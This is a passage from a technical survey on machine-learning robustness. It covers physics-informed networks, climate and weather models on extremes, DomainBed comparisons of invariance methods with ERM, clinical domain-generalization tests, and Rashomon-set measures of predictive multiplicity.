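|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

Gradual training starts at a low speed, then uses the resulting weights to start training at a slightly higher one. Because this works with the same network, the failures cannot be due to the network's size. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the penalty makes the loss a much more irregular function of the weights, and training gets stuck. Adjusting λ did not solve this, because a smaller λ made the loss smoother but gave solutions that violated the equation. On another equation, which combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, solving for one short time interval after another reduced the error from 94% to 2.4%.

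Equations with high-order derivatives are especially difficult. A ripple of 0.001·sin(100x) in the network's output is almost invisible, but its second derivative reaches 10. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) found that high-order equations amplify noise in the predictions, particularly early in training.

A penalty can also miss violations between the collocation points. Suppose the law is du/dt = 0 and u starts at 0, so u should always be 0. The developer checks the law only at t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A network could output 0 until t = 1.2, climb to 5 by t = 1.8 and then stay there. Its penalty would be zero, but every prediction after t = 1.2 would be wrong. Adding points makes such errors less likely, but Raissi and colleagues warn that the number needed may become a severe bottleneck in problems with many dimensions. In their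 own tests on Burgers' equation, the error varied erratically with the number of points. With 100 known values, it was 6.6% for 2,000 collocation points, 27% for 4,000 and 0.07% for 10,000.

*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) disputes the earlier explanation of the training failures. It argues that when the residual is close to zero but the solution is far from the true one, training has stopped too early rather than become trapped, and that these networks need the same numerical precision as conventional solvers. (FP64 stores each number in 64 bits.) The failures on simple equations therefore look fixable, either by gradual training or by more precise arithmetic. Neither fix checks the law between collocation points, so a low penalty still does not prove that a solution is right.

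Published reports of success also need careful reading. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on equations related to fluids, and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For instance, a network can look fast when compared with a solver running at far higher accuracy. They also found signs that researchers underreport negative results. Their review covers machine-learning solvers in general, not only physics-informed networks.

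### Exact conservation in a warmer climate

A network can satisfy a physical law exactly and still fail outside its training range. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) trained cloud networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet, then tested them after warming its surface by 4°C. In the tropics, where the new temperatures exceeded the training range, the unconstrained network, the one with a penalty and the one with exact conservation all made extremely large errors. Some predictions of how much convection moistens the air were five times too high.

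The conservation laws still held in the warmer climate, but they are only four equations for 218 outputs, which leaves 214 outputs free to vary. In the junction example, outflows of 9 and 1 balance just as well as the true outflows of 6 and 4.

The team made more progress by changing the inputs. Air can hold about 7% more water vapor per degree of warming, so a warmer climate contains amounts of vapor that were absent from the network's training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapor divided by the most the air can hold, changes much less. For example, it is 75% in a cold climate where air holds 15 of a possible 20 grams of vapor per kilogram, and also in a warm one where air holds 25.5 of a possible 34.

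In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) similarly transformed two further inputs, replacing temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air and rescaling the heat carried by evaporation from the surface. They trained models on an ocean planet 4°C colder than their reference climate, then tested them on an ocean planet 4°C warmer than the reference and on a cold planet with continents. The table gives the mean squared errors.

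| Model | Cold ocean planet (as in training) | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs and regularization | 198 | 483 | 224 |

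The transformations made almost no difference in the training climate but reduced the neural network's error in the warm climate by about 80%. They were less reliable when the geography changed. On the planet with continents, a linear model with the original inputs did better than the network with the transformations, unless the network also had regularization (standard techniques against overfitting). When the team trained the network on a cold planet with continents and tested it on the cold ocean planet, the transformations raised its error from 247 to 312. The team also notes that evaporation scales differently over land than over the ocean.

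Some networks cope with warming without such help. Beucler and colleagues cite one that predicts the effects of small ocean currents and another that classifies thunderstorms, and suggest that both succeeded because they rely on velocities, which change only slightly in a warmer climate. Even when the team trained networks on data from both the cold and the warm planet, the transformed networks were more accurate in about 95% of comparisons, and their errors depended less on which examples were in the training set. All these tests compared predictions with stored simulations rather than running the networks inside a climate model, where errors can build up.

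### Record-breaking weather

The leading AI weather models are trained on past weather and have no physical laws built in. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with HRES, a physics-based simulation run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The test used records from 2020, meaning weather more extreme than any in the training data for the same place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. The AI models were mostly more accurate over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and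 colleagues attributed this to the models' lack of physical principles.

The models' training loss offers another explanation. Minimizing squared error teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the average is 37.5°C, so the forecast will not show a new record even if the old one is 40°C. A single physical simulation may show 41°C, and may also do so on days when no record follows. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found this pattern in forecasts of heat records for 2022:

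| Model | Records that the model missed | Predicted records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |

A score calculated only on days with records ignores false alarms and therefore favors HRES, while a score that penalizes false alarms more than misses favors the AI models. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the forecasts contain similar amounts of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which recalibrates the forecasts before comparing them, finds that two AI models are the most informative in most settings. The choice of score may not fully explain the differences, since HRES also did better in comparisons by Zhang and colleagues that counted false alarms.

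Forecasts that give probabilities allow a fairer comparison. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two probabilistic AI models with the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physical simulations. For forecasts three days ahead, the mean squared errors of the AI models' predicted probabilities of a heat record were 21% and 24% lower than the ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. A simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but its probabilities remained less accurate than the AI models'.

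The result depends partly on which data researchers treat as the truth. The AI models also did better, by 7% to 19%, when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. But when checked against ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, the physical ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some lead times. The study covers only temperature in a single year. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two operational AI models had a larger relative advantage over the physical ensemble near cyclones than worldwide.

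Models without built-in laws can therefore forecast at least some unprecedented events better than a physical simulation, but this does not show that they would forecast well in any new climate. Record-breaking weather in one place may resemble ordinary weather elsewhere in the training data, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out failures further from that data. The AI models also depend on physics indirectly, because physics-based systems produce both their training data and the starting conditions for their forecasts. None of these studies compares the same network with and without a physical constraint.

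### Forces between atoms

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for atomic forces. Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces on atoms and then simulate how the atoms move. Usually the network predicts the energy of the whole arrangement, and the forces follow from how that energy changes as each atom moves. This conserves energy by construction. Predicting the forces directly is faster, and several groups have suggested that a network can learn energy conservation from the data.

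Small violations of energy conservation can add up in a long simulation. Suppose an atom moves around a circle of radius 1 and the predicted force has an error of 0.01, always in the direction of motion. Each circuit adds 2π × 0.01, or about 0.063 units of energy, and a thousand circuits add about 63. A force derived from an energy function adds no energy over a full circuit, because the atom returns to the same potential energy. A held-out test that compares individual forces would show only the error of 0.01.

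Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined direct-force models in simulations and concluded that researchers should use them with great care because their lack of energy conservation is hard to monitor and correct. They recommend first training a network on direct forces, which is fast, and then fine-tuning it to derive the forces from an energy. A simulation can then use both kinds of force, which avoids the unphysical effects and keeps almost all of the speed gain.

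## Why plain empirical risk minimization often does as well

Developers can build energy conservation into a network because they already know the law. Methods such as IRM look for unknown invariances, but in careful comparisons they rarely do much better than ERM on the pooled data. Nastl and Hardt found this for tabular data in 2024, and earlier work on images had found the same.

### DomainBed

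Domain generalization is the problem of training on several environments and predicting in a new one. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for it, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs every method under the same conditions.

The first version compares nine methods on seven image datasets. Two datasets are artificial and consist of the Colored MNIST digits from the IRM paper and digits rotated by different angles. The other five contain real images. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras at four places. Each environment serves in turn as the test set. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz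 trained models with 20 random settings and selected one. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for three ways of selecting the model. Of the methods not yet introduced, Mixup blends examples from different environments, and MLDG is designed to learn how to generalize from one environment to another. The last four methods push the features towards the same distribution in every environment.

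| Method | Selected on training environments | Selected by leaving out one training environment | Selected on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
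| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No competing method's average exceeded ERM's by more than 0.9 points. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on all four datasets where the paper compares them. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these results to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and add that some competing methods might outperform ERM if they used the same techniques.

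Training on the real images included random crops, mirror images, color changes and occasional conversion to gray, and this augmentation imposed some invariance requirements on ERM. The comparison therefore shows that the other methods added little to ERM with standard augmentation.

### Choosing a model without data from the new environment

Developers usually choose a method's settings, such as λ in IRM, by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This can cancel the benefit of an invariance method, as Colored MNIST shows.

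Colored MNIST has three environments, in which color matches the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images. Shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. When the 10% environment is the test set, color matches the label for 85% of the training images. A model that uses color therefore scores 85% on held-out training data, which beats any model that uses only shape, but it scores 10% on the test set. When either of the other environments is the test set, the training data includes the 10% environment. Color is then almost useless for predicting the training labels, so ERM learns shape and scores up to 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the 52.0% that ERM achieved. All nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

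When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on data from the test environment, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. IRM had therefore produced good models that they missed when using the ordinary selection rule. This dataset also accounts for IRM's small lead in the last column of the table; on the other six, IRM's average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

A developer who has no data from the new environment can't select this way. Leaving out one training environment at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because when the reversed environment is the test set, color predicts the label in both of the remaining ones. Any selection rule relies on an assumption about how the new environment will resemble the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

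### Tests on hospital data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, including satellite images, tumor slides and online reviews. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reports that in WILDS, neither IRM nor CORAL improved on ERM on any of the seven datasets. On tumor slides from a new hospital, both were more than 10% less accurate than ERM.

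Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with seven other methods on about 650,000 chest X-rays from four collections and on records of 30,680 intensive-care patients. They scored each model by how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For eight diagnoses on X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, ERM scored 0.862 and the other methods between 0.794 and 0.857. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but this gap is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score between runs, which was 0.053.

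The task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. ERM did as well in the new region as a model trained there, so there was no real shift to overcome. Increasing the weight of an invariance penalty lowered the score.

The team therefore created a shift by adding a feature that copied the label but was sometimes wrong. It was wrong 90% of the time in the new region. They selected models either on the training regions or on a separate validation region, where the feature was useless because it was wrong half the time.

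| Share of wrong values in the three training regions | ERM, selected on training regions | Best rival, selected on training regions | ERM, selected on validation region | Best rival, selected on validation region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The invariance methods helped most when the false clue was almost perfect in training, but even then they scored far below the roughly 0.87 achieved by a model without that clue. In that case, selecting the ERM model on the validation region raised the score by 0.373, about four times as much as switching to the best alternative method. A developer who can get a small amount of data from an intermediate environment may gain more by using it for model selection than by changing the training method.

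At least four things could explain ERM's strong results. ERM may already learn the right features from varied data, the invariance methods may train badly, the tests may contain no shift that hurts models relying on spurious features, or pretraining may already have covered the test data.

### Varied data can do the work of a penalty

In Colored MNIST, ERM learned shape once the training data included an environment with reversed colors. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) confirms this by adding a fourth environment. When color in the added environment had its usual relation to the label, the tested methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. Most of that gap disappeared when the added environment also had reversed colors.

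The clinical study has a similar result. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered the patients' weight data to make weight a misleading predictor of the outcome. Increasing the difference between the training regions helped both methods about equally, raising ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556 and IRM's from 0.386 to 0.557.

Networks may also learn useful features without relying on them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* finds that even classifiers that depend heavily on backgrounds often represent the object too. Retraining only the last layer matched or beat the leading methods on tests of reliance on spurious features. But the background would still predict the label if the last layer were retrained on the same mixture of images, so the developer still needs some examples in which the background is misleading.

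### Training difficulties explain losses, not ties

As described earlier, IRMv1 can miss the invariant solution even with unlimited data. The DomainBed results suggest that IRM can also fall behind ERM because it trains poorly. On the DomainNet dataset, ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and Group DRO 33.7%. Selecting models on the test environment raised IRM only to 36.0%, so poor model selection was not the main cause of its gap with ERM. IRM with a very small penalty weight λ is effectively ERM, which suggests that none of the 20 random hyperparameter settings trained as well as ERM.

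CORAL trained without this difficulty. It scored 41.8% on DomainNet and came within 0.2 points of ERM's average under all three selection rules. IRM also trained well enough on Colored MNIST to reach 70.2% accuracy out of a possible 75%. Bad training can therefore explain why some methods do worse than ERM, but not why those that train well only match it.

### Tests that reward the spurious feature

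An invariance method can beat ERM only if using the feature it ignores reduces accuracy in the new environment. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and x1 = y + noise in every environment. A second feature, x2, equals a·y + noise, where a = 1 in training but may differ elsewhere. The two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best model in training predicts the sign of x1 + x2, while an invariant model predicts the sign of x1.

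| Value of a in the new environment | Accuracy with x1 only | Accuracy with x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 50% |

The model that uses x2 is more accurate until a falls below about 0.41. The invariant model would still score lower in a test environment where the link has lost half its strength, even though that environment has a spurious feature and a real shift.

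*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition: the spurious link must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

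The conditions lead to a simple check. Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher off-distribution accuracy. Formally, there is a number c such that, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − c·Φ⁻¹(off-distribution accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about ten times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The pattern requires c to be positive. In the example, a model that gives x2 a weight w between 0 and 1 has a transformed accuracy of (1 + w)/√(1 + w²) in training and (1 + a·w)/√(1 + w²) in the new environment. Both rise with w if a = 1, so the models lie on a rising line, but the second falls as the first rises if a is 0 or −1. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line does not occur when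 a test meets their conditions.

They examined popular datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in its data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. If patients at the test hospital also have tubes, a model that relies on the tube will pass the test but miss untreated patients.

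This explanation fits the evidence well. IRM beat ERM where experimenters reversed the spurious correlation, as in the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, and it gained little elsewhere. But a harmful shift is not enough to give IRM an advantage. The shift in Colored MNIST is extremely harmful, yet all nine methods tied on it when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models using the training environments.

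Whether a test is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. If most hospitals that adopt a model resemble the test hospitals in WILDS, ERM's good average is a fair forecast of how it will perform in them. Restricting tests to datasets without accuracy on the line would then exaggerate the value of invariance methods. A falling line also doesn't prove that models use a spurious feature. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce a falling line.

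### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set can show accuracy on the line as a whole and still contain many examples on which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples with a method called OODSelect. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each model got right. The method gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. A penalty keeps the subset at a chosen size. The team then measured the correlation on models not used in the selection.

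The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tumor slides, one hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (photographs) | 800 | 30% |
| Tumor slides, another hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 25,000 | 47% |
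| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole test set and −0.60 for the subset. The MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations do not establish a claim that strong, because they measure the direction of a trend and not its size. Suppose one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of patients and 20 points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher, and although it does worse on most patients, the difference for them is small.

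A search over tens of thousands of examples might also find a reversed subset by chance. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The reversal weakened but remained when the team used some families of network to select examples and others to test them. These checks use new models but not new patients, so they don't show that anyone could recognize the affected patients in advance. Mislabeled examples could contribute, since a more accurate model disagrees with a wrong label more often, but they can hardly make up 77% of a dataset.

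Medical characteristics partly distinguish the X-ray subset from the full test set. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set, and the proportions by sex and race also differed. For most of the other datasets, nobody has the information needed to say what the selected examples have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues had language models propose descriptions, but the results were inconsistent.

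### Pretraining as an explanation

Most DomainBed networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs before being trained on any of the training environments. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual testing procedure may leak information about the test data. Pretraining is one possible source of this leakage, since a network pretrained on a million photographs has already learned from images similar to those in a photographic test set. This is consistent with ERM's accuracy on PACS, which is 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons.

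Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. They trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound, and also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, without further training. One dataset shows people, animals and cartoon figures performing the same seven actions. CLIP recognized the action 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the best method trained on two of the three groups and 93% for networks trained on the test group itself. On first-person videos of kitchen work, CLIP scored 33% and ERM 60%. Pretraining can therefore solve a shift that its data cover without any invariance method, but may help little with one they don't cover.

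Pretraining can't be the whole explanation for the ties, because DomainBed used a small network without pretraining on rotated digits, and all nine methods still scored between 97.9% and 98.1%.

### Pretrained models in 2026

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables. They receive the labeled training rows as part of their input and predict new rows without changing their weights. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. For turnout, the new environment was the southern United States. Scores on the ranking scale fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 off-distribution, and models with higher in-distribution scores tended to have higher off-distribution scores.

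Accuracy on the line thus seems to hold for these models too, though each dataset gives at most nine points to judge by. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables instead of synthetic ones does not make models more robust. That comparison is doubtful, because they count one model, TabFM, as pretrained on real data but elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic. They didn't test any invariance method, so we can't tell from the study whether one would help.

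For multimodal data, Dong and colleagues compared ERM with eight specialized methods, giving each the same tuning budget and selecting models on the training environments. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. The table compares ERM with two of these methods, JAT, which trains the features to carry as little information as possible about the environment, and MOOSA, which adds extra tasks such as predicting one signal from another.

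| Task | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Some of these gains were more than marginal. Across all the combinations of signals tested, MOOSA beat ERM in all ten comparisons with several training environments, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, the method that most directly requires invariance across environments, also beat ERM in all ten, but by only 0.5 to 4.1 points. Other methods were less reliable. MBCD was the best on kitchen actions but the worst on motor faults, where it scored below ERM.

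Training on more environments had a larger effect than most of the methods. ERM averaged 51.3% when trained on one kitchen and 59.8% when trained on two, although part of this gain may come from having more data. A second benchmark, *MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable to specialized training. It combines five domain-generalization techniques with a standard multimodal method, and the combinations often beat the leading published systems.

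### What a tie in average accuracy leaves open

Two methods can have nearly the same average accuracy but respond very differently to a particular change. In Dong and colleagues' tests on people, animals and cartoons, MOOSA scored 71.0% and SimMMDG 70.8%. When the input was corrupted, for example with blurred video or wind noise, MOOSA ranked first of the nine methods and SimMMDG seventh. A third method, CMRF, was 0.4 points more accurate than ERM on the original data but ranked last at distinguishing its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

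A method's average score can also stay the same when it swaps one shortcut for another, for example by relying less on the background and more on some other cue. Li et al. (2023), in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, point out that most tests assume a single shortcut, although real data usually contain several. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, challenge the assumption that off-distribution scores reflect the failures of deployed systems, and compare these scores with known failures of question-answering models.

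A developer who wants a diagnosis not to depend on a chest tube therefore has to test for that directly, for instance by editing the tubes out of X-rays and counting how many diagnoses change. As in the earlier fog example, many could change while accuracy stays the same.

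## How much constraints shrink the set of equally accurate models

Editing the chest tube out of an X-ray tests one model on two versions of the same image. Underspecification can also make equally accurate models disagree about the same patient, and a useful constraint should reduce this disagreement. To measure the reduction, we need to define "equally accurate" and choose a measure of disagreement.

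### Measuring disagreement

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose loss is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's loss:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, usually with the lowest-loss model as the reference. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) instead uses a fixed threshold, L(f) ≤ ε. The choice of definition determines whether a constraint is certain to shrink the set.

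Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set disagree on individual inputs. Suppose three models estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank lends if the estimate is at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Repays? | Model A (reference) | Model B | Model C | Range of scores | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
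| 2 | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 5 | No | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.44 |

Each model makes one wrong decision, so all three are 80% accurate. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which the models' decisions conflict. Here it is 60%, because the models disagree on applicants 3, 4 and 5. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the reference model with another from the set. Switching from A to B changes the decisions on applicants 3 and 5, and switching from A to C changes those on 4 and 5, so the discrepancy is 40%.

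Both measures depend only on decisions. Applicant 3 counts as a conflict although the scores differ by only 0.02, while applicant 1 doesn't count although the scores differ by 0.30. The range of scores and Rashomon capacity both avoid this problem. Hsu and Calmon calculate the capacity by giving each model a weight and finding the single forecast with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' scores. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, in bits. They then choose the weights that make this smallest average distance, C, as large as possible. The capacity is 2^C. It is 1 if all the scores are the same and equals the number of classes if, for each class, some model is certain that it is the answer. For applicant 4, whose scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the closest forecast is 0.5, which gives C = 0.28 and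 a capacity of 1.21.

Models with similar accuracy can disagree widely on real data, and the disagreement can be greater for some groups than for others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% for linear models that predict rearrest, with a tolerance of 1%. In a rearrest task in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. The same paper found that results vary considerably depending on whether loss, ranking ability or calibration defines the set of models.

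### How far the two-feature set shrinks

In the two-feature example, x2 equals x1 in training. If x1 has mean zero and variance 1, the loss exceeds its minimum by (w1 + w2 − 1)². The Rashomon set for a tolerance of 0.01 above the minimum loss therefore contains every model with w1 + w2 between 0.9 and 1.1. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) shows that for linear regression with uncorrelated features on the same scale, the set is a ball around the best weights. Correlation stretches the ball, and because x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated, the set here is an infinitely long strip. Restricting w2 to values between −2 and 2 makes the strip's area finite.

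The prediction at (1, −1) is w1 − w2, which equals (w1 + w2) − 2·w2. It ranges from 0.9 − 4 = −3.1 to 1.1 + 4 = 5.1, a span of 8.2.

Now add noise with standard deviation s = 0.5 to x2 during training. As shown earlier, this adds s²·w2² to the loss, and the set becomes the ellipse

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + 0.25·w2² ≤ 0.01

The predictions at (1, −1) then span a range of 2·√(0.01·(1 + 4/s²)), or about 0.82. The table compares this range with those under two other requirements. One requires both weights to be nonnegative, which makes the model monotonic in both features, and the other requires w2 to be exactly zero.

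| Requirement | Area of the set | Span of predictions at (1, 1) | Span of predictions at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Neither weight negative | 0.20 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Augmentation with s = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| w2 = 0 | 0 (a line) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Monotonicity removes three quarters of the set, but the remaining models' predictions at (1, −1) range from −1.1 to 1.1, so they don't even agree on the sign. Augmentation works much better, and fixing w2 leaves only the disagreement that the tolerance allows.

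None of this improvement is visible at (1, 1) or anywhere else in the held-out set, because every ordinary test example has x2 = x1. A developer who measured multiplicity only on that set would conclude that the constraints had achieved nothing. The measurement has to include inputs on which x1 and x2 differ, though these don't need labels.

### When a constraint is certain to shrink the set

If the loss threshold stays fixed, adding a constraint can only remove models. Any measure that depends on the most extreme models, such as ambiguity, the range of scores or Rashomon capacity, must then fall or stay the same. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, call such measures monotonic and identify which common ones qualify. The standard deviation of scores and self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree, are not monotonic.

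Suppose three classifiers approve applicants whose test result is above −1, 0 and 1 respectively. For an applicant with a result of 0.5, the first two approve and the third rejects, so one of the three pairs of classifiers agrees. If a constraint removes the middle classifier, the only remaining pair disagrees. Self-consistency for this applicant falls from 33% to zero, although the set is smaller and the ambiguity is unchanged.

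Ganesh and colleagues also list discrepancy as monotonic, but this holds only while the reference model stays the same. With the middle classifier as the reference, switching to either of the others changes the decisions for applicants on one side of zero. If the classifier at −1 becomes the reference, switching to the one at 1 changes the decisions on both sides.

The guarantee no longer holds if the threshold is set relative to the best constrained model. In a purely underspecified problem, the constraint doesn't change the best achievable loss, so the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises in a structural failure, such as the earlier example where x2 equals y in training. If the noise variance is 1, the best model that ignores x2 has a loss of 1, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 leaves no models. A threshold of 0.01 above the constrained optimum admits every model with w2 = 0 and w1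 between 0.9 and 1.1, none of which was in the original set.

### A fairness constraint that added disagreement

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give an example in which a fairness constraint brings new models into the set of best models and increases disagreement. In a population with two groups, a classifier predicts "yes" for everyone above some threshold on a single feature. Without the constraint, the only best threshold is 0. At that threshold, the gaps between the groups in true positive and false positive rates average 0.15. If the developer requires an average gap of at most 0.10, the threshold 0 no longer qualifies, and two others, one on each side of it, tie for best. People who fall between these thresholds get a "yes" from one classifier and a "no" from the other.

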